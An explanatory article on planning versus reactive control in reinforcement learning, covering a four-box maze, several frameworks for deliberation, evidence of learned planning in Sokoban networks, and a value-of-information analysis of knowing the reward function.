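# Planning and deliberation as adaptation to a known reward function

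## Agents, observations, actions and reward functions

Planning and deliberation mean comparing several possible actions before taking one. An agent that plans predicts where each option would lead, scores the predictions with a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each state or step), and uses the scores to choose. If the reward function changes and the agent can apply the new one, its next choice can change too. A reactive policy maps observations directly to actions, and any fit it has to a reward function comes from earlier training or design. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn from interaction to collect as much reward as possible. Psychologists study much the same contrast in animals, which they call goal-directed behaviour and habit.

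### The basic vocabulary

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses throughout. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. A transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each new state. In a maze with solid walls these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but in general they can fall in between. For example, when the battery of Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is low, it may or may not last through another search. "Markov" refers to the requirement that a state contain everything about the past that bears on the future.

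Often the agent cannot see the whole state s. It receives an observation o instead, such as a camera image of one side of a room, and its best basis for acting is its history h, the sequence of observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the problem in this more general form. If the agent knows how the environment works and can see the full state, the history adds nothing and s can replace h. An agent that sees the state but is still learning how the environment works can use its history, because past transitions are evidence about future ones.

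The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. The agent receives a series of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … and aims to maximize the expected value of its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For example, a reward of 1 that arrives third adds 0.81 to the return if γ = 0.9, and nothing if γ = 0, since only the first reward then counts. A function that scores whole outcomes instead of single steps is usually called a utility function.

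A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, or π(a | h) if the agent has to rely on its history h. Sutton and Barto count anything from a lookup table to an extensive search as a policy, so an agent that plans at every step also has one, because its planning produces an action for every state. Planning and reacting differ in how the agent selects the action.

A value function estimates future return. V(s; π, R) is the expected return from state s for an agent that follows π, and Q(s, a; π, R) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. Textbooks usually omit R because the reward function is fixed for the whole problem. Including it shows that a stored value applies to a particular reward function. If R changes, the stored value is still the value under the old reward function.

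Finally, a model is what the agent uses to predict how the environment will respond. Given a state and an action, the models in Sutton and Barto return a next state and a next reward. Some return every possibility with its probability. Others return a single possibility, sampled according to those probabilities, and are often much easier to build. For example, simulating the sum of twelve dice takes a few lines of code, but working out the probability of every total takes more care. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, represent a learned model as estimated transitions, rewards and starting states. The transitions and rewards can go out of date separately. When an animal in a maze gets thirsty, for instance, the reward it gets from water changes but the corridors stay the same.

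### Three degrees of knowing a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards but isn't given the reward function R that produces them. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change its task at will. They add that this limits the agent's control, and that it may still know a good deal, even everything, about how its rewards arise. The task can be hard even with complete knowledge, as it is for people who understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still fail to solve it. What the agent can do with a model depends on how much it knows about R.

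A reward function counts as "known" only if the agent can score any outcome it can represent. Chess and Go programs meet this condition. The rules determine the result of any finished game, including games that nobody ever plays, so a program can search through lines of play and score how each one ends.

An agent may instead have only a description of the goal, such as the word "thirst", an instruction to tidy the kitchen, or a picture of the finished job. Zhu writes the policy of such an agent as π(a | h, g), where g is the task. The description identifies a reward function without giving its scores. An agent that has practised with the description can act on it directly. To compare imagined outcomes, however, the agent has to turn the description into numbers, and the description may leave much unspecified. Zhu assumes that each task comes with its reward function, but concedes in a note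 that designing one is an engineering problem, since a robot's reward function might have to weigh success against time, energy and safety.

The least informed agent learns about the reward function only from the rewards it receives after acting. Its evidence is limited to the actions it has tried, in the states where it tried them, under the reward function that held at the time, so an action it has never taken could yield any reward.

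Planning compares imagined outcomes, for which the agent receives no reward. A model of the transitions alone predicts possible futures but doesn't rank them. The planner must therefore be able to score those futures itself or have a good estimate of the scores, usually one fitted to past rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, planned with the exact rules. Its successor MuZero, which Alver and Precup cite as an example of the same kind of planning applied to video games, had to learn its model, including the rewards, from play.

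A fitted guess is reliable only in conditions like those that produced it. The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which rats pressed a lever for sugar-water. Until they had drunk sugar-water while thirsty, the rats behaved as if they did not realise that it is especially satisfying in that state. They presumably knew what the lever delivered, but they had no score for the drink when thirsty because they had never tasted it in that state.

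### A maze with four boxes

Sutton and Barto adapt a small maze from Niv, Joel and Dayan's *A normative perspective on motivation*. A rat turns left or right twice and ends in one of four boxes, with rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3 from left to right. A well-trained rat goes left and then right to get 4. Suppose someone then puts the rat directly into that box, where it finds only 1. If the rat plans with a map of the maze, it turns right twice on its next run and gets 3. If it relies on stored action values, it has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before those values reflect the smaller reward.

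Replacing the fixed rewards with needs makes the change of reward function explicit. In this variation, the boxes hold food, water, salt and warmth, in that order, and the animal has one need at a time. The box that matches the need gives a reward of 1, and the other three give 0. This produces four reward functions over the same corridors. It also follows Niv and colleagues, who treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of research on the two kinds of control, gives the everyday example that water is more valuable to a thirsty animal.

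The entrance junction is A, the junction to its left is B, and the one to its right is C. Every route takes two turns, so discounting does not change which route is best, and γ can be 1.

| Active need | Turn at A | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Food | left | left, at B |
| Water | left | right, at B |
| Salt | right | left, at C |
| Warmth | right | right, at C |

Suppose an animal has trained while hungry until it turns left at A and left at B out of habit, and then it becomes thirsty. It still makes the same turns and reaches food, which is no longer rewarding. The habit doesn't include a record of the outcome the turns were meant to reach, so the change of need doesn't alter it. If the animal learns only from rewards, it has to make unrewarded trips until the habit weakens, and then find the water by trying other turns. Learning the route to salt takes longer. With the simplest learning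 rule, which updates the value of each turn from the value of the junction it leads to, the first chance visit to the salt box raises only the value of turning left at C. The value of turning right at A does not rise until a later trip through C.

A habit can remain correct after some changes to the reward function. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a paper on how bodily states alter the pull of cues for reward, points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the best policy. Sharper hunger might raise the reward for food from 1 to 10, but the left-left habit would still be right. Thirst moves the reward to another box, and according to the paper, stored values cannot adjust to that change without retraining.

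An animal with a map does better, provided it can also score the boxes. It imagines the four routes, which end in food, water, salt and warmth. On its first trip while thirsty, it scores these 0, 1, 0 and 0, so it turns left and then right. It can do this without ever having drunk in the maze, as long as it noticed the water box while looking for food. The map helps much less without the scores. An animal that remembers where every box is, but learns the value of each one only from rewards, has no reason to prefer any route and has to sample the boxes again. The map still saves it some work, because after a single reward at the right box, it knows which way to turn at every junction on the way there.

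The animal can also reach the water without a map if it is trained under each need in turn and its current need is part of what it observes. It can then store the four rows of the table and recall "left, right" when thirsty as quickly as "left, left" when hungry. Niv and colleagues suggest that habits direct behaviour properly only in the motivational states that held during training. For an animal trained under all four needs, this restriction matters only if a fifth need arises.

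### Two separate questions

The animal following a habit it learned while hungry differs from the animal with the map in two ways. Its choice doesn't depend on its current need, and it does almost no computation when it reaches the turn. So we can't tell which difference mattered just from the fact that the animal with the map reached the water.

The benefit of letting an animal's choices depend on the reward function is best measured by comparing an animal that makes the same turns whatever it needs with one whose turns change with its needs, by whatever means. The size of the benefit depends on how often the need changes and how much the best routes for different needs differ. The benefit is zero for an animal that is always hungry, however good its map is.

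The other question is how much an animal gains by computing that dependence when it decides instead of storing it in advance. In the four-box maze, the map-reader and an animal that has memorised a route for each need make the same turns and collect the same rewards, but the memoriser decides faster. The map-reader earns more reward only when a need arises that training left out and the animal can score it, or when there are too many combinations of need and place to prepare for each one.

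An agent can use a model either when it has to act or beforehand, so having a model does not settle this second question. Alver and Precup distinguish decision-time planning, which runs the model forward from the current state to pick a single action, from background planning, which uses the model to keep improving a stored value estimate that the agent looks up when it has to act. Both can respond to a new reward function without more trips through the maze. An agent that knew at breakfast that it would be thirsty by noon could revise its stored turns during the morning, then walk to the water without further planning.

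## What it means to deliberate and what it means to react

An animal that revises its route at breakfast but walks to water by habit at noon is hard to classify as deliberating or reacting. The habitual route gets it the water it needs, but it doesn't compare alternatives on the way. Several writers have tried to distinguish the two, and they classify cases like this differently. Some look at what a system computes when it acts, while others look only at its behaviour.

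### Propose, promote, act

In 2022 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut split deliberation into three steps: proposing candidates, promoting some over others, and acting on the result. He gave each step a type, which states what goes in and what comes out:

- Propose: S → Δ{X}
- Promote: S → {X} → {V}
- Act: {X × V} → A

S stands for states, X for candidates, V for weights and A for activity in the world. Curly brackets mean a collection, and Δ means a probability distribution. Propose takes a state and draws a collection of one or more candidates. Promote takes the state and the collection and returns a weight for each candidate. Act turns the weighted candidates into activity. For the thirsty animal with a map of the four-box maze, the candidates are the four routes, the weights are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the activity is a left turn.

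These types cover a wide range of systems. Promote can score each candidate, or sort candidates by comparison without scoring them. Act can pick a single winner or shift weight among candidates that all survive. Natural selection shifts weight. Mutation produces the proposals, survival tests them, and the successful variants become more common. In an ant colony, the paths of individual workers are the proposals, and chemical trails draw more workers to the paths that led to good food, without any single ant having to compare paths.

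Sourbut defines a reaction as the case with exactly one candidate, so there is nothing for Promote to choose between. A reaction can still be very effective. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, computes the direction in which the error falls fastest and takes a step that way. It considers only one candidate for each step, yet it achieves results comparable to natural selection's with far fewer resources, because that candidate is usually good, unlike most random mutations.

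Since a reaction is a deliberation with one candidate, the scheme fits everything, even a rock, whose only candidate is whatever it does anyway. Sourbut conceded that the framing felt somewhat vacuous. It is informative only when a system generates a definite number of candidates. A rock meets this condition because nothing in it produces alternatives.

A thermostat is harder to classify. The simplest kind turns the heating on when the temperature is below the target and off otherwise. Sourbut classes it as a reaction, but *searching for searching for search*, an essay on recognising search inside neural networks, suggests one could also think of it as searching over the options "up" and "down".

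Each description could be literally true of a different device. Suppose a second thermostat predicts that the room will be one degree warmer after an hour of heating and one degree cooler without it. It picks the option whose predicted temperature is closer to G, with ties going to "off". This thermostat turns the heating on exactly when T is below G, so its switching record would match the first one's. The two can behave differently if the owner replaces the second thermostat's scoring rule with one that counts only the gas bill, because it then leaves the heating off. The owner can't give the first thermostat this new rule, since its only adjustable setting is G.

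Comparing candidates gives an agent this kind of flexibility only if their scores come from the current reward function. An agent with stored action values looks up each available action and takes the one with the highest value. Sourbut accepts that such an agent deliberates in a very basic way. But the rat with stored values in Sutton and Barto's maze keeps heading for a box whose reward has shrunk, because those values come from the old reward function.

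### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, while working at the AI company Conjecture, distinguished systems by when they optimise. A direct optimiser works out an answer to each situation as it arises, for example by searching a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser learns a function from many solved cases and afterwards only evaluates it. The learning takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over every later use.

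Millidge took his formulas from Bayesian statistics, where the answer to a problem is a set of parameters for a probability distribution. Readers pointed out several faults. An early version maximised a loss that it should have minimised. The amortised formula searched over one set of parameters, φ, and then labelled the result θ, the symbol for another set. And the direct formula described fitting a distribution, although a chess program choosing a move is just looking for the best move. With these points repaired, and with actions in place of distributions, the formulas become:

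- Direct: a = argmax over a′ in A of U(a′; h, R)
- Amortised: φ* = argmin over φ of E[L(a*, f_φ(h))], and then a = f_φ*(h)

In the direct formula, U is the return the agent predicts for option a′, given its history h and the reward function R. A is the set of options it has time to examine. In the amortised formula, f_φ is the learned function, and L is the penalty for answering differently from the known solution a*. The expectation E is taken over a collection of pairs (h, a*). Reinforcement learning usually has no such collection, so it relies on substitutes, such as value estimates that the agent improves step by step from the rewards it receives.

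A direct optimiser uses R when it chooses an action, whereas an amortised optimiser uses R during training to determine which answers count as solutions. Replacing R after training therefore changes the direct optimiser's next action but leaves f_φ* unchanged.

Millidge also compared the two under unlimited computation, where the direct optimiser would find the best action and the amortised one would find the best possible summary of its data. One reader objected that unlimited computation could also generate unlimited data, and an amortised agent trained on all of it would learn the same solutions. The objection holds for any reward function that the data cover, but not for one that nobody had thought of when the data were made.

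Many systems both deliberate and react. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained networks pick out promising moves and estimate how good a position is, so the search can skip most moves and stop well before the end of the game. Millidge thinks people also do both, acting automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important enough.

### Selection and control

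In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes systems that can try an option and then discard it from systems that cannot. A selection process builds a candidate, gets feedback on it and tries again, and only the final output counts. His example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that tests one possible solution after another. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each choice it makes has real effects and alters the choices that come next.

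Demski counts a gambler's choice among several slot machines with fixed odds as a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. This is so even though each pull might seem like a harmless test, since it doesn't change the odds of later ones.

A chess program combines the two, since it cannot take back a move on the board but can first examine and reject thousands of imagined ones. Its search is only as good as its model, and whether the chosen move was good depends on the real game. A guided missile may have a model without any search. Demski is not sure how real missiles work, but supposes that one could track its target with a simple model and then steer by a formula.

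He remained unsure about his own distinction. He raised the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems, like the chess program, need both.

### Where the distinctions disagree

The following systems show that the terms "deliberative", "direct", "model-based" and "decision-time" are not synonyms.

| System | Compares candidates when it acts? | Direct or amortised? | Model of the environment? | Response to a new reward function it can apply |
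|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reflex | No | Amortised | None | None without retraining |
| Stored action values | Yes | Amortised | None | None without retraining |
| Action values that a model updates between decisions | Yes | Amortised | Used beforehand | After the next update |
| Missile that steers by formula | No | Unclear | Used when acting | Only to a new target |
| Program that drafts ten replies and scores them | Yes | Direct | None | Immediate |
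| Chess program with search | Yes | Direct | Used when acting | Immediate |

Millidge treats the distinction between model-based and model-free methods as closely related to the one between direct and amortised optimisation, but the two don't always match. The program that drafts replies optimises directly without predicting how the world will respond. The agent that updates its values between decisions has a model, but only looks up stored values when it acts. Alver and Precup's contrast between decision-time and background planning describes that agent well, but it applies only to agents that plan with a model, so it doesn't cover the trained reflex or the stored action values.

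Psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit adds another complication, because an agent can reliably reach a goal without deliberating about how to reach it. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that goal-directed behaviour, as AI safety researchers use the phrase, may correspond to having a model. A reply points out that AlphaZero's network seems to pursue its goals even without the search that normally accompanies it. Another example from the discussion is a much simpler agent that gets out of a maze by keeping its right hand on the wall. This works in any maze whose walls are all connected, and the agent needs neither a model nor a list of alternatives.

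### Changing the reward and retraining nothing

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* borrows an example from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in which two programs play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which searches every continuation and assumes the opponent always makes the best reply. The other looks up its moves in a giant table. They can play every game identically, so watching them play will not show which one is searching.

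If we reverse the rule so that three in a row loses, the minimax program, given the new rule, plays by it from the next move, but the table still contains moves that aim for three in a row.

This suggests a general behavioural test. The experimenter picks a new reward function R′ under which a different action is best and gives it to the agent in a usable form, while keeping everything the agent has learned fixed. The experimenter then observes the agent's first choice, before it has received any reward under R′. If that choice changes to suit R′, the agent's policy depends on the current reward function. Later choices are weaker evidence because the agent may have started to learn from the new rewards. Psychologists run a version of this test on rats by spoiling a food that the animals have learned to work for.

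The test measures whether an agent's choices depend on the reward function. An agent can pass without deliberating, since an animal that has memorised a route for each need does as well as one that reads a map. The test is harder if the reward function was absent from training, although a network that generalises well might still pass. An agent can also deliberate and fail. If the reward function changes, a chess program with a fixed scoring rule will still search thoroughly for moves that suit the old rule. To tell whether an agent computes the dependence as it acts, we need other evidence, such as how long it takes to choose or what happens inside it.

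*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses a related idea to recognise agents. It defines them as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition considers a change in the consequences of actions, while the behavioural test changes what those consequences are worth. In the maze, the equivalent would be swapping the corridors instead of making the animal thirsty rather than hungry. An animal with a map and a way to score the boxes can respond to either change if it finds out about it.

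Whether a system counts as adapting under this definition depends on how much of its history one includes. If the corridors had been laid out differently during training, the system would have learned a different habit, so even a trained reflex seems to adapt. Once training is over and its results are fixed, the same reflex doesn't adapt.

*Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, describes a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from a system's observed behaviour. This method cannot distinguish minimax from a table that contains the same moves, which would require intervening or examining the system's internals.

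Freezing what a system has learned also distinguishes adaptation by evolution or training from adaptation by deliberation. A Venus flytrap's snap suits its diet because natural selection acted on many variants over many generations, but the plant compares nothing when it snaps. If the local insects became poisonous, the trap would keep closing on them until selection changed the species. A climbing plant does some comparing within its own lifetime, sending out tendrils and growing along the supports that hold and lead to light. Training a reflex policy by reinforcement learning resembles the flytrap's evolution, with rewards in place of survival.

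### A network that is told its goal

A reward-conditioned policy takes a description of the goal as an extra input, much as the animal with four memorised routes uses its current need. The policy passes the behavioural test for goals its training prepared it for. It still reacts by Sourbut's definition, because it doesn't compare candidates, and it is still amortised by Millidge's, because it learned its answers beforehand.

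### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

A harder case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network has three layers with memory, which run three times before every move. It plays as well as some programs with explicit planners, which raises the question of whether it learned to plan.

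Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this design and found that it solved an extra 4.7% of levels when made to stand still for six steps at the start of each one. The benefit was largest on difficult levels. Without forced pauses, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers replaced these circles with pauses of the same length, the network went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. It seems to use the circles to gain time for computation.

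Extra computation could help even a network that relies on complicated rules of thumb, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

For the first condition, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the network's future behaviour from its internal activity. One set predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored between 0.91 and 0.94 for the four directions, compared with about 0.4 for probes that saw only the board. The network evidently computes information about its future pushes that a simple classifier cannot get from the board alone.

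The evidence for evaluation comes mostly from watching plans change. In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues also built levels where a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing that box straight onto the target seals off another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10, and three for length 14. A search that works backwards from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern.

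To test whether the network's encoded plans influence its moves, researchers edited its activity to encode a long route instead of the short one it normally takes. Edits to the third layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, which shows that the encoded plans do influence the moves.

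It was less clear whether the network chooses between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought its behaviour pointed to search, but their probes gave "very little evidence" of it. They couldn't find several plans represented at once, or anything that assigned values to plans, and they couldn't rule out that the network was using heuristics that cover several steps.

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of what was missing. They found parts of the network that directly represent movement in a given direction at each square. The network begins a path at each box and each target, and its weights extend the paths one square at a time in the direction of movement. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes it. Where two routes for the same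 box conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This is close to Sourbut's scheme, since the network strengthens or weakens several candidate routes and the winner determines the move. The weights that extend the paths also work as a partial model, since they encode where a box will go when pushed in each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

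The network optimises something slightly different from the reward it was trained on. Training penalised it 0.1 for each step, but the activity that represents a path doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes short routes because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one tends to connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

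The behavioural test also gives a mixed result. If someone moves a target, the network's picture of the board changes and it can plan a route to the new place. Bush and colleagues give examples of it planning while walls appear and disappear, so it can also take account of some changes in what its actions lead to. But the reward function isn't part of its input. If the designers began to reward keeping boxes off the targets, a network with frozen weights would still push the boxes onto them, because the board would look the same. The network deliberates about how to reach a goal fixed by its training, and can adjust only to changes that show on the board.

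### Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs its network once from input to output, called a forward pass, then adds the token to its input and runs the network again. Even if every pass is a reaction, the sequence of passes can amount to deliberation. A comment on *searching for searching for search* gives the example of asking a model to list ten options, rate each one by a stated criterion and pick the best, which current models do very reliably. The list contains the proposals, the ratings promote some over others, and the final answer is the act. If the user states a different criterion, the ratings and the answer can change without retraining.

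Bush and colleagues' third condition also applies here, so the written ratings have to influence the choice. A model might instead settle on an answer early and write ratings to match. One could check by changing a rating in the text and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the visible comparison didn't produce the choice.

The same comment argues that each pass also contains a small search, since the network scores every possible next token before one is chosen. In Sourbut's terms, this counts as several candidates with weights, but it is the same minimal sort of comparison that an agent with stored action values makes. The scores come from a learned function, and the network can produce them without working out what would follow from each token.

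### Whether a single pass can search

Researchers disagree about whether a network could carry out a fuller search within one forward pass. Millidge doubts that powerful search would develop there. Searching usually means repeating an operation many times and branching on the results, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and no loops. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer's weights also run only once per pass at a given position in the text. To evaluate ten candidates at that position, the network would need something like ten copies of the evaluating circuit.

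Some of his readers thought this too confident. They argued that nobody knows exactly what a direct optimiser requires, and that such networks can compute a very wide range of functions. One added that language models imitate people who plan, and so probably do something close to search themselves. Another replied that enough training could produce rules of thumb that look like planning from outside but involve no search.

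The Sokoban results are relevant to this dispute, though much of the evidence comes from networks with memory. Such a network can continue a plan from one move to the next, as the long corridors show. It also does not need many copies of a circuit, because it applies the same weights at every square and can extend many paths at once. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory and has to choose each move in a single pass. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for comparison in 2024 played much worse than their network with memory.

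A fixed number of layers limits how long a search can run. *searching for searching for search* notes that a search with no set end can only be approximated within one pass. One pass can still fit a search over a few steps, especially if the network can extend its candidates in parallel. A longer search needs somewhere to keep its partial results between passes, such as the Sokoban network's memory or the text a language model has already written.

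## What it is worth to fit the choice to the current reward function

We can calculate the benefit of letting choices depend on the reward function if we know how likely each reward function is and how well each policy does under it.

### The gain formula

Suppose the animal starts each trip through the maze with a random need, drawn from a known distribution. Let U be the utility function for that need. Given a reward function R, U scores a whole trip by its return under R. Let V_U(π) be the expected score under U of an agent that follows policy π.

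A reward-blind agent has to follow one policy whatever U turns out to be. The most it can earn on average is max_π E_U[V_U(π)], where E_U is the average over the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that knows U before it acts can pick the best policy for it, and earns E_U[max_π V_U(π)] on average. The gain from fitting the choice to the reward function is the difference:

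Gain = E_U[max_π V_U(π)] − max_π E_U[V_U(π)]

The formula ignores how the informed agent finds its policy, so a memorised route for each need counts as much as a search.

The gain is never negative. Let π₀ be the best blind policy. Under any particular U, the best policy for U scores at least as much as π₀, because π₀ is one of the policies the informed agent could choose. So max_π V_U(π) − V_U(π₀) is zero or more for every U, and the average of these differences is also zero or more:

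Gain = E_U[max_π V_U(π) − V_U(π₀)] ≥ 0

V_U(π) is the sum over all trips x of P(x | π)U(x), where P(x | π) is the probability that policy π produces trip x. If P(x | π) is the same under every U, averaging V_U(π) over U replaces U(x) with its average, Ū(x). The best blind policy, π₀, is therefore the one that is optimal for Ū, and we can find it by solving a single ordinary optimization problem.

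In the maze with four equally likely needs, each box is worth 0.25 on average, so a blind animal earns 0.25 per trip whichever route it takes. An animal that knows its need earns 1, so the gain is 0.75. Now suppose the animal is hungry on 70% of trips and has each of the other needs on 10%. The blind animal always goes to the food and earns 0.7, so the gain falls to 0.3. When each need has its own box and every match gives a reward of 1, the gain is 1 minus the probability of the most common need.

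The gain also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the probabilities stay the same but water gives a thirsty animal a reward of 10. Water is then worth 1 on average and food 0.7, so the best blind policy is to go to the water every time, although the animal is thirsty on only one trip in ten. An informed animal gets 0.7 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.9 on average, so the gain is 0.9.

The best blind policy can even be one that no informed animal would use. Suppose the animal is always either hungry or thirsty, with equal probability, and the salt box now holds wet mash, which gives a reward of 0.6 in either state. The blind animal does best with the mash, because food and water each give it only 0.5 on average. An informed animal always goes to the food or the water and gets 1, so the gain is 0.4.

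The result about averages holds only if the agent learns nothing about U while it acts. If it learns, its later actions depend on U, and P(x | π) is no longer the same for every U. For example, suppose an animal has one of the four needs, all equally likely, for ten trips. It earns 2.5 on average if it always repeats one route, and 10 if it knows its need. But an animal that doesn't know its need at first can try one box after another and stay with the first that rewards it. It fails 1.5 times on average and earns 8.5. Knowing the need in advance therefore adds only 1.5 over trying the boxes, compared with 7.5 over repeating one route.

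### Information about the reward

Decision analysts call this kind of gain the expected value of perfect information. It is the expected payoff of choosing after learning an uncertain fact, here the reward function, minus the expected payoff of choosing without knowing it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) with measuring information by the increase in expected utility, and Ronald Howard (1967) with measuring it by the most one should pay for it. A university lecture, *The value of information*, equivalently describes the expected value of perfect information as the expected loss of the best uninformed action, which is the average shortfall of π₀ in the proof above.

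Howard gave a worked example in a 1966 article that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. A company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids lower than its rivals, it wins the contract and its profit is its bid minus the cost. Its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then supposed that a clairvoyant offers to reveal one or both of the unknowns.

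| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | 0 |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half the cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just below it, if it exceeds 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just below the rival bid, if it exceeds the cost | 56/96 | 29/96 |

In planning terms, the cost is part of the reward function because it determines what winning is worth, while the rival bid is part of the environment because it determines whether a given bid wins. Knowing the cost is worth little here because it changes the best bid only slightly, to something between 1 and 1.5, whereas knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins.

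The last row of the table exceeds the sum of the two before it, so each piece of information is worth more when combined with the other. The effect is much stronger in the maze. With four equally likely needs, an animal that knows only its need or only what each box holds earns 0.25, while an animal that knows both earns 1.

Howard treated clairvoyance as an upper limit, since no real investigation could tell the company more. The company should not pay cost accountants more than 1/96, for instance. Similarly, an animal in the equal-needs maze can gain at most 0.75 from any cue about its need. A poor cue can do harm if the animal trusts it completely. If the animal is hungry on 70% of trips and misreads its need half the time, it gets 0.5, which is less than it would get by going to the food every time.

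Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure and Howard's can disagree when people dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that, across different problems with the same utility function, the two measures are guaranteed to rank information the same way only if utility is linear in money. In one of its examples, two departments of a firm have the same attitude to risk. When their risk tolerance is between $2,200 and $4,850, one department's information increases expected utility more, but the other's is worth a higher price. This disagreement doesn't arise for an agent that maximises expected return and pays for information out of that same return.

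### When the gain is zero

The proof also shows that fitting the choice to the reward function is worth nothing only if one policy is optimal for every U that could occur. Otherwise π₀ falls short under some U, so its average shortfall is above zero. One policy can be optimal even for very different utility functions. For example, if the food box also held water, salt and a heater, "left, left" would suit all four needs.

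Some changes to a reward function preserve the best policy in every environment. Scaling all rewards by a positive factor, as sharper hunger does, is one. Another is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. They can do so safely if they give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

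F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trip, these additions almost entirely cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second move, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T moves, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If trips never end, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If trips do end, the designers can make this term zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. In both cases, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best.

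For example, suppose junction B in the maze has a potential of 2 and every other place has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the animal gets a bonus of 2 for turning left at A and loses 2 when it leaves B, so the total for each route is unchanged. If the designers gave the bonus without the later deduction, an animal that needed salt would turn left, because the bonus of 2 is more than the 1 it could get from the salt.

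*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other addition to the reward can make the original best policy suboptimal unless we assume more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions.

Both results concern reward changes that preserve the best policy across a whole range of environments. In a particular maze, many other changes also preserve it. For example, giving a hungry animal a reward of 0.3 for water as well as 1 for food is not potential-based shaping, but the animal's best route still leads to the food. To find out whether the gain is zero in a known environment, we have to compare the best policies under the two reward functions.

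### Where on the route the gain arises

The gain can be divided among the steps of a trip. Let V*_U(s) be the highest expected return from state s under U, and Q*_U(s, a) the highest expected return if the agent first takes action a. The loss from that action is L_U(s, a) = V*_U(s) − Q*_U(s, a), which is zero if a is optimal under U. The gain is the expected sum of the blind policy's losses, with later ones discounted:

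Gain = E[L_U(s₀, a₀) + γL_U(s₁, a₁) + γ²L_U(s₂, a₂) + …]

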